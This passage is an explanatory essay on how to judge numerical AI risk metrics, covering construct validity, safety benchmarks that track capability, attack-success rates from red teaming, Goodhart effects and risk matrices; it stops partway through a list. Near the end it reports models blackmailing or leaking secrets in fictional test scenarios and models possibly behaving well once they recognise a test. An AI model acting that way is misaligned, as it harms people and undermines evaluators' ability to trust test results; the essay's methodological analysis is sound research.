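# How to judge numerical metrics proposed for AI risk assessment

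## What a risk metric is made of, and what pseudo-quantification is

Metrics for AI risk are numbers that developers, researchers and regulators use to describe how dangerous an AI system is or could become. Some come from tests, some from models of how an attack or accident would unfold, some from one person's judgement, and a few from legislators who had to set a threshold somewhere. A 5% from a test with 400 trials looks the same on the page as a 5% from a researcher's intuition, but they carry very different amounts of information.

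*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards' definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes the chance of unexpected profit. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Safety work uses this narrower definition.

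A metric is a rule that assigns a number to a system or situation, together with a claim about what the number means. The definition includes the claim because most problems with metrics arise there. For example, people can agree on how many of 200 questions a model answered correctly but disagree about whether that count measures dangerous biological capability.

### The numbers in circulation

Benchmark scores are the most familiar kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Attack-success rates are similar, but they measure the share of testers' attempts to get a model past its safeguards that worked. Benchmark scores already have regulatory consequences. Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the EU Code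 of Practice, a voluntary rulebook. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lets a developer skip outside testing of a new model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe" to an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can place models tested on different tasks on a common scale. One index in current use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

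Modelled expected harm is a sum of money or a number of deaths per year that an analyst calculates from a chain of estimates. To estimate it, AI risk modellers have drawn on cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) the most mature earlier attempt. FAIR splits cyber risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much a loss costs.

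People often state probabilities of catastrophe without giving a model that readers can inspect. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

Composite grades combine many ratings into a mark or a short report. One framework that Jackson and colleagues review adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear engineering, to AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They estimate risk levels in bands and collect the results in a "risk report card".

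A threshold constant sets the point at which a duty begins and doesn't itself measure anything. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). California's SB 53, which the document archive AGORA (2025) reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws target the most advanced models, so the tenfold difference suggests that neither figure marks a natural boundary. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned when it was published that hundreds of models could cross the EU threshold within a few years.

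### The working parts

All these numbers come apart into the same pieces, which an invented example can show. Suppose an analyst wants a figure for the yearly damage from criminals who use a certain AI model to break into hospital computers, and writes:

expected loss = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

With 200 attempts, a 5% success rate and €2 million per success, the answer is €20 million a year.

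The three inputs are parameters, meaning numbers that someone must set before the formula gives a result. The formula gives the same €20 million whether the 5% comes from a test with hired hackers, insurance records, a panel of experts, or an earlier paper that copied it from another source.

An analyst who is unsure of a parameter can replace the single number with a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to ranges of possible values. For the attempts per year, there might be a 10% chance of fewer than 50, an 80% chance of 50 to 600, and a 10% chance of more. A computer then draws a value for each parameter, runs the formula, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of losses instead of a single figure.

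A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in a test's results. Say the 5% came from a test in which 20 of 400 break-in attempts succeeded. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 3% to about 7%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate for the test conditions. But if real criminals are more skilled than the testers, or real hospitals have better defences than the test network, the real-world rate can lie far outside the interval. An expert who offers "between 3% and 7%" without any test is reporting a belief, and only that expert's record with earlier forecasts can show how reliable such a range is.

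An inventory of any metric has six entries.

| Part | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property the metric's maker wants to capture but cannot observe directly, such as safety | The number tracks something else |
| Scale | What the gaps and ratios between values mean | People multiply or average numbers that give only an order |
| Formula | The rule that turns inputs into a result | An equally reasonable rule gives a very different result |
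| Parameters | The numbers someone must fix beforehand | Nobody can trace where a value came from |
| Combination of steps | The way the maker joins partial results into one figure | The maker treats connected events as independent |
| Test record | Past comparisons of the metric with data that played no part in building it | There are none |

In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) say that a risk metric should return the same value as long as the system has not changed, measure the construct it is supposed to measure, differ between two models only where the difference in risk is meaningful, and improve when the model improves. Repeatability is easy to achieve, since even a number that nobody can interpret may be repeatable. Measuring the intended construct is harder. For fairness alone, the paper reports more than 70 metrics, which reflect different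 views of what fairness is.

The choice of formula matters because plausible formulas can give very different results from the same data. The mathematician Neal Koblitz described a classroom exercise that shows this in *Mathematics as Propaganda* (1981; later printed in a Czech journal as *Matematika jako propaganda*, 1984). He gave first-year students three plausible models of world population, each starting with 4 billion people and 2% annual growth. After a century, the population is 29.6 billion if the growth rate stays at 2%, 7.9 billion if growth slows as numbers rise, and 9.5 billion if the growth rate itself shrinks by 2% a year. Koblitz then asked what to conclude from the three incompatible predictions. Usually nobody knew what to say, because the students expected mathematics to supply one definite answer.

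### Huntington's ratios

Pseudo-quantification means giving a number whose precision or mathematical form goes beyond what the measurements and evidence support. Excess precision, such as a forecaster with no data giving a figure of 13.7%, is easier to spot than excess form. The best-known dispute about excess form concerned three fractions that contained no numbers.

The Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that developing countries become unstable when demands on the political system outgrow its institutions. On page 55 he set the argument out like this:

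social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social mobilization here means the spread of city life, schooling and mass media, which raises people's expectations. Mobility opportunities are their chances of getting ahead, and institutionalization is roughly the strength of political parties, courts and similar institutions.

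Koblitz objected that Huntington never explained in what sense these were equations. He doubted that a single number could capture any of the seven quantities, and he asked what their units were. He also showed that, by ordinary algebra, the equations imply that social mobilization equals economic development times mobility opportunities times political institutionalization times political instability. Anyone who takes the equations literally has to accept this as a finding about developing countries.

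A woman Koblitz knew made the same criticism in a seminar on historical method, and the professors and other students objected. Some of them had trouble following the algebra, and they were not used to doubting an eminent authority who argued with equations. The fractions bothered Koblitz less than this effect on readers, who hesitate to attack a claim that comes with a formula but would quickly attack one in ordinary language.

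Serge Lang, a Yale mathematician, took the matter to the US National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect new members and rejected Huntington in 1986 and again in 1987. Huntington was president of the American Political Science Association and had ranked sixth among living political scientists by citations, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA, 1987). Barron reports in *NAS Rejects Huntington For Second Straight Year* that Lang had spent more than a year sending members a file of documents against Huntington, and that the second rejection followed a floor fight before 530 members. In his Harvard Crimson article, *On a Recent Non-Election to the NAS*, Lang accused Huntington of giving "the illusion of setting a scientific stage for his statements".

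The vote is poor evidence about the mathematics. In his article, Lang also attacked Huntington's writing on the Vietnam War. Eleven social scientists in the Academy circulated a letter in which they defended Huntington's use of mathematics and raised the possibility that politics had decided the first vote. According to Barron, Huntington replied that his critics took the symbols to mean more than he intended.

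Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a better defence. After Koblitz renewed the attack in *A tale of three equations; or the emperors have no clothes* (1988), Simon replied in the same journal with *Unclad emperors* (1988). He pointed out that people constantly reason about more and less without units, and that scientists draw conclusions from diagrams without caring about the exact shape of the curves. Such reasoning uses only the order of the magnitudes. Read this way, Huntington's first fraction means that frustration rises with mobilization and falls with development, which is a real claim that could be false. Elizabeth Ann Kelley tested a similar claim in a thesis on 27 European societies. She found that in the less developed ones, a wider gap between the rates of social mobilization and economic growth went with more instability, once she held institutions and repression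 constant.

Simon's defence supports Huntington's idea but does little to justify the fraction. If Huntington meant only that frustration rises with mobilization and falls with development, he could as well have subtracted development from mobilization. The two formulas agree on the direction of change when only one quantity changes, but if both double, the fraction stays the same while the difference doubles. In the modernizing countries Huntington studied, both quantities tend to rise together, so the ordinal claim doesn't determine whether frustration will grow. The fraction does give an answer, but Huntington offered no measurements to support it.

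### The legal demand for risk estimates

Developers of the most advanced AI models must now provide regulators with risk assessments. In the EU, Article 55(1) of the AI Act legally requires them to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One way to show compliance is to sign the Code of Practice, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than the alternatives. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

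Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to risk modelling (Measure 3.3), which means working out how a model could lead to harm, and to risk estimation (Measure 3.4), which means estimating "the probability and severity of harm". For both they must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The European Commission's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus among specialists on what the phrase should cover. Nuclear engineers have had workable methods since the 1970s, but those methods assume that analysts can list in advance most of the ways a plant can fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose system, because people use it for almost anything.

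The estimate may also take different forms, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and may be expressed in numbers or words. One of the chapter's examples is "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high". This is harmless as a position on a grid, and Simon would have approved of that use, but as a multiplication it has Huntington's problem, because nobody has defined the product of "unlikely" and "high".

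SB 53, in AGORA's text of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the severity of harm but not for how probable a risk must be to count as "material." Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and must release summaries of their assessments when they deploy a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries for models in internal use, by default every three months.

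The same law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that publishes an estimate of a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe would therefore benefit from recording how it arrived at the figure.

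## Whether the number measures what it is named after

A safety score helps a risk assessment only if it depends on how safe the model is. Some safety scores depend more on how capable the model is, or on whether the questions are multiple choice. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s because they wanted to measure things like anxiety and intelligence but could observe only how people answered tests.

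### A network of expected relations

An employer can check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with the work they do after a year in the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests that have no such obvious standard for comparison. They imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no such relation, and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises.) A researcher who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to interpret the 0.50. But if the researcher calls it a test of anxiety, someone could object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing.

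If a test measures students' anxiety, its scores should agree with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and with how much painful electric shocks disturb their thinking. If it measures ambition, its scores should go with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expected relations a nomological network. A researcher whose results keep contradicting the network has to drop the claim about what the test measures or revise the theory. Favourable results don't prove the claim, so a researcher can only adopt the construct for as long as its predictions hold. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists have rarely followed this advice, so nobody knows how valid many of their popular measures are.

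A nomological network for harmlessness might predict that a model with a high score also refuses dangerous requests that arrive in small steps, causes fewer incidents after release, and scores lower if researchers deliberately train it to comply with harmful requests. For capabilities such as reasoning, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes comparing benchmark data with the relations that theory predicts, for example between reasoning and working memory. But it is difficult to find a theory that fits language models. Some studies suggest that they reason very well with very poor working memory, which would be odd in a person. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers cannot apply theories of human ability to language models without distorting those theories.

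*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) objects to the emphasis on correlation. It argues that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is not a valid test of reading because reading ability has no effect on feet. The first condition is a serious one for AI safety. If "harmlessness" is only a collective name for several behaviours that don't vary together, a harmlessness test has nothing to measure, however well its scores correlate with other scores.

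Borsboom and his colleagues' account better captures what people mean when they say that a test measures something. But nobody can observe a model's harmlessness directly, so most of the evidence on whether their conditions hold is still correlational. Experiments come closer to what they ask for. Researchers can train a model to behave badly and check whether its score falls, an experiment that psychologists could hardly run on people.

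### Two constructs, two methods

Every score reflects both what the tester wants to measure and the method used to measure it. For example, a questionnaire score can partly reflect a person's habit of ticking "agree" whatever the question. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to separate the two by measuring at least two constructs, each with at least two methods, and examining all the correlations together. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is convergent evidence, and a lack of strong agreement between tests of different constructs is discriminant evidence.

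Suppose a team tests 40 models for harmlessness and general capability. It measures each construct twice, once with multiple-choice questions and once with open tasks that a second language model grades. The four scores form six pairs to correlate. The correlations below are invented to show three ways the results might turn out.

| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Sound tests | Capability in disguise | Format dominates |
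|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (choice) and harmlessness (open) | Construct | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Capability (choice) and capability (open) | Construct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Harmlessness (choice) and capability (choice) | Format | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Harmlessness (open) and capability (open) | Format | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Harmlessness (choice) and capability (open) | Nothing | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
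| Harmlessness (open) and capability (choice) | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Campbell and Fiske want scores that measure the same construct by different methods to have correlations clearly above zero. These correlations should be higher than those between scores that differ in both construct and method, and higher than those between scores that share only a method. The constructs should also correlate with each other in the same pattern whatever the method, which a team can check only with three or more constructs.

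The sound tests meet these conditions. In the case of disguised capability, the multiple-choice harmlessness test correlates at 0.65 with capability measured in a different format, but at only 0.20 with the other harmlessness test, so it probably measures how good models are at exams. The open harmlessness test may be fine, since a low correlation between two tests doesn't show which one is faulty. In the last column, scores in the same format correlate regardless of what the team meant them to measure.

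The conditions are comparative, so harmlessness and capability don't have to be unrelated. A more capable model may really cause fewer accidents.

Psychologists have abandoned constructs on this kind of evidence. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was meant to measure something other than ordinary intelligence. In data from 1936, its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with the matching parts of an ordinary mental test were 0.31 for memory, 0.48 for comprehension and 0.47 for vocabulary. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

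### What benchmark authors check

Few benchmark papers do all of the groundwork for such a check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The review started from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that were clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, selected the 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

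Of the 445 papers, 78% define what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that experts use many different definitions or have no clear one. Harmlessness is one example. In 12% of the papers, all the questions came from data that was easily available (convenience sampling), and in another 27% some of them did. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other 84% can't tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance. Only 53% offer any evidence that the benchmark is valid.

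Convenience samples can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from these questions provides little evidence about arithmetic with large numbers, which is harder for language models.

Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released outside these conferences.

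Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors:

- define the phenomenon
- measure that phenomenon and nothing else
- choose questions that represent the whole task
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for models having seen the questions
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors models make
- justify the benchmark's validity

Someone who only wants to use a benchmark can check its paper against the same list. If the paper leaves out a justification, the benchmark may still be valid, but the user has to validate it.

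### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known check of how closely safety benchmarks track capability. It collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, put each benchmark on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that differs most between models. That sum captured 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. The paper then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, with every safety score oriented so that higher meant safer.

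| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy test | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |

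For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore correlated with capability as strongly as capability benchmarks do with each other. A company could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score, and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's term for this is safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues count negative correlations with capability as low, because capability gains cannot pass for safety gains on those benchmarks. That suits their purpose, but it doesn't establish discriminant validity, since a correlation of −0.67 ties a benchmark to capability about as strongly as one of 0.67. It may also be true and important that the more capable models of 2024 flattered their users more. Likewise, a high positive correlation counts against a benchmark only if the construct is supposed to be independent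 of capability. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Whether a calibration score measures calibration depends on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The ranking of chat models by Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score rewards a model for being right as well as for being calibrated, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of models that differ in accuracy.

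Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and dropped eight that had technical problems or barely separated the models. Among the rest, safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Benchmarks of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more with capability benchmarks than with others under their own label. Capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" correlated about as well across the two labels as within them.

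A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, as in the last column of the invented table. When the researchers used both as predictors, format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, the effect of concept disappeared.

BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, looks mislabelled as a measure of bias. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They also found that benchmarks of over-refusal,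 meaning the rejection of harmless requests, correlated positively with each other and negatively with benchmarks of refusal, as their designers intended.

Weak agreement among safety benchmarks could mean that the tests are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several separate things. Desai and colleagues leave this open. Either way, a model's good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence that it will score well on another.

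Researchers also disagree about the general capability factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Kearns, in an Oxford master's thesis, suspected that such a factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in its network. He tested this on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. Using a standard factor model, he found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. Size explained just under half of the differences between models on that factor.

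Kearns then built a model in which size feeds into abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It produced three large factors instead of one dominant one. But his own comparisons weaken the explanation based on size. A version with the S-curve but without size produced nearly the same three factors, which suggests that the curve accounted for most of the change, and all three factors still correlated with size. His model's average prediction error on tasks it had not seen was lower than an existing method's (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. He tested no safety benchmarks, so it is unknown whether the approach would help with them.

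Many of these studies use few models, which makes their correlations unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. With seven models, there was an apparent trade-off between R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behaviour from unsafe ones, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with those seven models but +0.02 with 18. A rough 95% interval for the seven-model correlation runs from about −0.9 to +0.2, so that result was compatible with no relation. For a correlation of 0.80 across 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, the interval is about 0.6 to 0.9, though the true uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble each other.

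The same audit found convergent evidence for AgentHarm, whose scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests, after adjusting for general knowledge. But AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, so a good score could reflect incompetence rather than restraint. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, and it also wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge as unsafe.

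### Comparing attack-success rates

Attack-success rates come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Although these rates count events and so sound easier to interpret than a score for "ethics", Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that they often cannot support a comparison between systems or between methods of attack.

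In many studies, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow. One team reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method on the same model. These percentages measure different things, because the team generated 392 answers per request for its own method and kept the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request for the rival. If one try works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

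The requests used in a test may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 prompts that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would plainly be allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety.

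Someone or something also has to decide whether an attack worked, and often this is another language model. Its errors shift the result:

measured rate = share of real successes it catches × true rate + share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)

A judge that decides whether attacks succeeded can make one of two equally safe systems look considerably less safe, even if it is equally accurate on both. For example, attacks might succeed half the time on each system, with the judge right 80% of the time. If the judge catches 76% of the successes on system A and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the successes on system B and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%. Testers who measure the judge's two error rates separately for each system can use them to calculate the true rate, which is 50% in both cases.

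Success rates from different studies are comparable if the studies used similar requests, allowed the same number of tries, defined success the same way, and either used judges with the same error rates or corrected for the difference. Researchers often leave out the details readers need to check this.

### What happens once a score matters

A metric can start out valid and lose its validity through use. Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At first, the score correlates with the construct. Once people have a reason to raise the score, they look for the easiest way to do so, which may raise it without changing the construct.

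R-Judge's headline metric, F1, can rank a program that ignores the records above models that partly distinguish safe from unsafe ones. F1 combines precision (how many "unsafe" verdicts are right) with recall (how many unsafe records the model catches). Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

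Companies can also choose which numbers to publish. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score in recent commercial model releases, although it seems to reflect reasoning ability. Rules can also give developers a reason to want low scores on capability benchmarks, as the EU Code's exemption from outside testing does.

Training on the test is the most direct way for a metric to lose validity. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may contain a benchmark's questions and answers, so developers can contaminate their training data without intending to. Cronbach and Meehl discussed the human equivalent, coaching. A test still measures something real if coaching improves pupils' performance in school along with their scores, but it is a poor measure of ability if coaching raises only the scores. Researchers made a similar comparison for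 AI by giving models new questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The models did significantly worse on the new questions, and Bean and colleagues take contamination to be the likely cause. They add that a benchmark can lose validity even if no question leaks, because developers keep the techniques that happen to do well on it.

New, secret questions help against contamination, but they don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested. Cronbach and Meehl also discussed a human version of this problem. Psychologists had given people the same questionnaire under two instructions, to tell the truth and to look good to an employer. If the scores differ a lot between the two, they can reflect a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. A language model gets no such instruction, but a scenario may contain clues that it is artificial, and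 training may have taught the model to behave well when such clues are present.

Low rates of bad behaviour are hard to interpret because a model may have recognised that it was being tested. In fictional scenarios that let models blackmail people or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues recorded such behaviour in 85% of Mistral-Large's decisions and 1% of o3-mini's. The 1% could mean that o3-mini rarely does such things, or that it recognised the fiction. The 85% indicates what Mistral-Large will do in such a scenario, but not how often it would do so in real use. Testers can compare results on versions of the same task with more and fewer signs of a test. A large gap shows that the original score partly measured test recognition. A small gap is weaker evidence that recognition had no effect, because even the most realistic version may contain clues that the testers overlooked.

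## Checks on the scale and the formula that need no data

A metric can measure the right property and still mislead if its formula uses arithmetic that isn't valid for its numbers. Readers can often find such errors by hand, before anyone has collected data on how well the metric works.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation is measurable. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. He classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information those numbers carry.

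| Scale | What the numbers show | Harmless changes | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common value | Type of incident |
| Ordinal | More or less | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Severity rated 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
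| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios between values | Deaths, euros |

For example, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so the ratio of two depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Two million euros, however, is still twice one million euros after both are converted to another currency.

Stevens admitted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal scores, which his own rules forbid, and he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose. The averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between successive scores are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's typology to design statistical software ignore its early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis.

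The dispute is mostly about which statistics to forbid, and Stevens's relabelling test is useful whoever is right. If a conclusion changes when someone relabels the scores in a way that preserves all their information, it came from the choice of labels rather than from that information.

### Multiplying ratings

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Many versions also score likelihood and severity and multiply the two scores. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing the security of generative AI, scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means an attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, and a 5 means almost anyone can run it with automated tools. An impact of 1 is a negligible loss of quality, and a 5 is a catastrophe such as a complete bypass of the model's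 safety measures.

An attack that is very hard to carry out and bypasses all safety measures therefore scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a very easy attack that slightly lowers the quality of answers (5 × 1 = 5). The definitions of the levels don't imply that these risks are equal.

The product also fails the relabelling test. A risk with likelihood 5 and impact 2 scores 10, and a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8. Suppose the assessors had labelled the five impact levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. The first risk would still score 10, but the second would score 16.

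When real quantities lie behind the scores, the ranking can be badly wrong. Imagine a company that uses these bands:

| Score | Probability in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Below €10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | €1 million to €10 million |
| 5 | Above 50% | Above €10 million |

A company's chatbot has a 60% chance per year of leaking some customer details, which would cost €200,000. Its AI agent has a 0.8% chance per year of destroying a client's records, which would cost €500 million. When the company multiplies its likelihood and severity ratings, the leak scores 5 × 3 = 15 and the destroyed records score 2 × 5 = 10. The company would therefore put the leak first, although the expected loss is €120,000 a year for the leak and €4 million a year for the records.

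The open-ended top band makes this case worse, but giving it an upper limit wouldn't solve the problem. A 12% chance of losing €1.1 million scores 4 × 4 = 16 and has an expected loss of €132,000, while a 9% chance of losing €9 million scores only 3 × 4 = 12 and has an expected loss of €810,000.

If every band is ten times as wide as the one below it, each level represents a power of ten, so assessors should add the scores instead of multiplying them. For example, a risk scored 1 and 5 and a risk scored 3 and 3 have similar expected losses. Their scores both add up to 6, but the products are 5 and 9. Even with addition, the higher-scored risk is certain to be larger only if the totals differ by at least two points.

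### Cox's results

Louis Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these problems occur in typical risk matrices. Such a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10%. It can give the same rating to hazards of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two hazards. Two users may give the same hazard opposite ratings because each has to judge how severe an uncertain consequence is.

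*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce leak is rated negligible in severity, so it comes out as a medium risk and the ten-pound leak as a high risk. Yet the one-ounce leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the ten-pound leak.

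On a chart of probability against severity, all the points with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve. The cells of a risk matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through cells, and neighbouring cells contain overlapping ranges of risk.

Cox asked what a matrix could still achieve. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions in plain terms:

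- Every risk in a red (top) cell is larger than every risk in a green (bottom) cell.
- A small rise in probability and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red.
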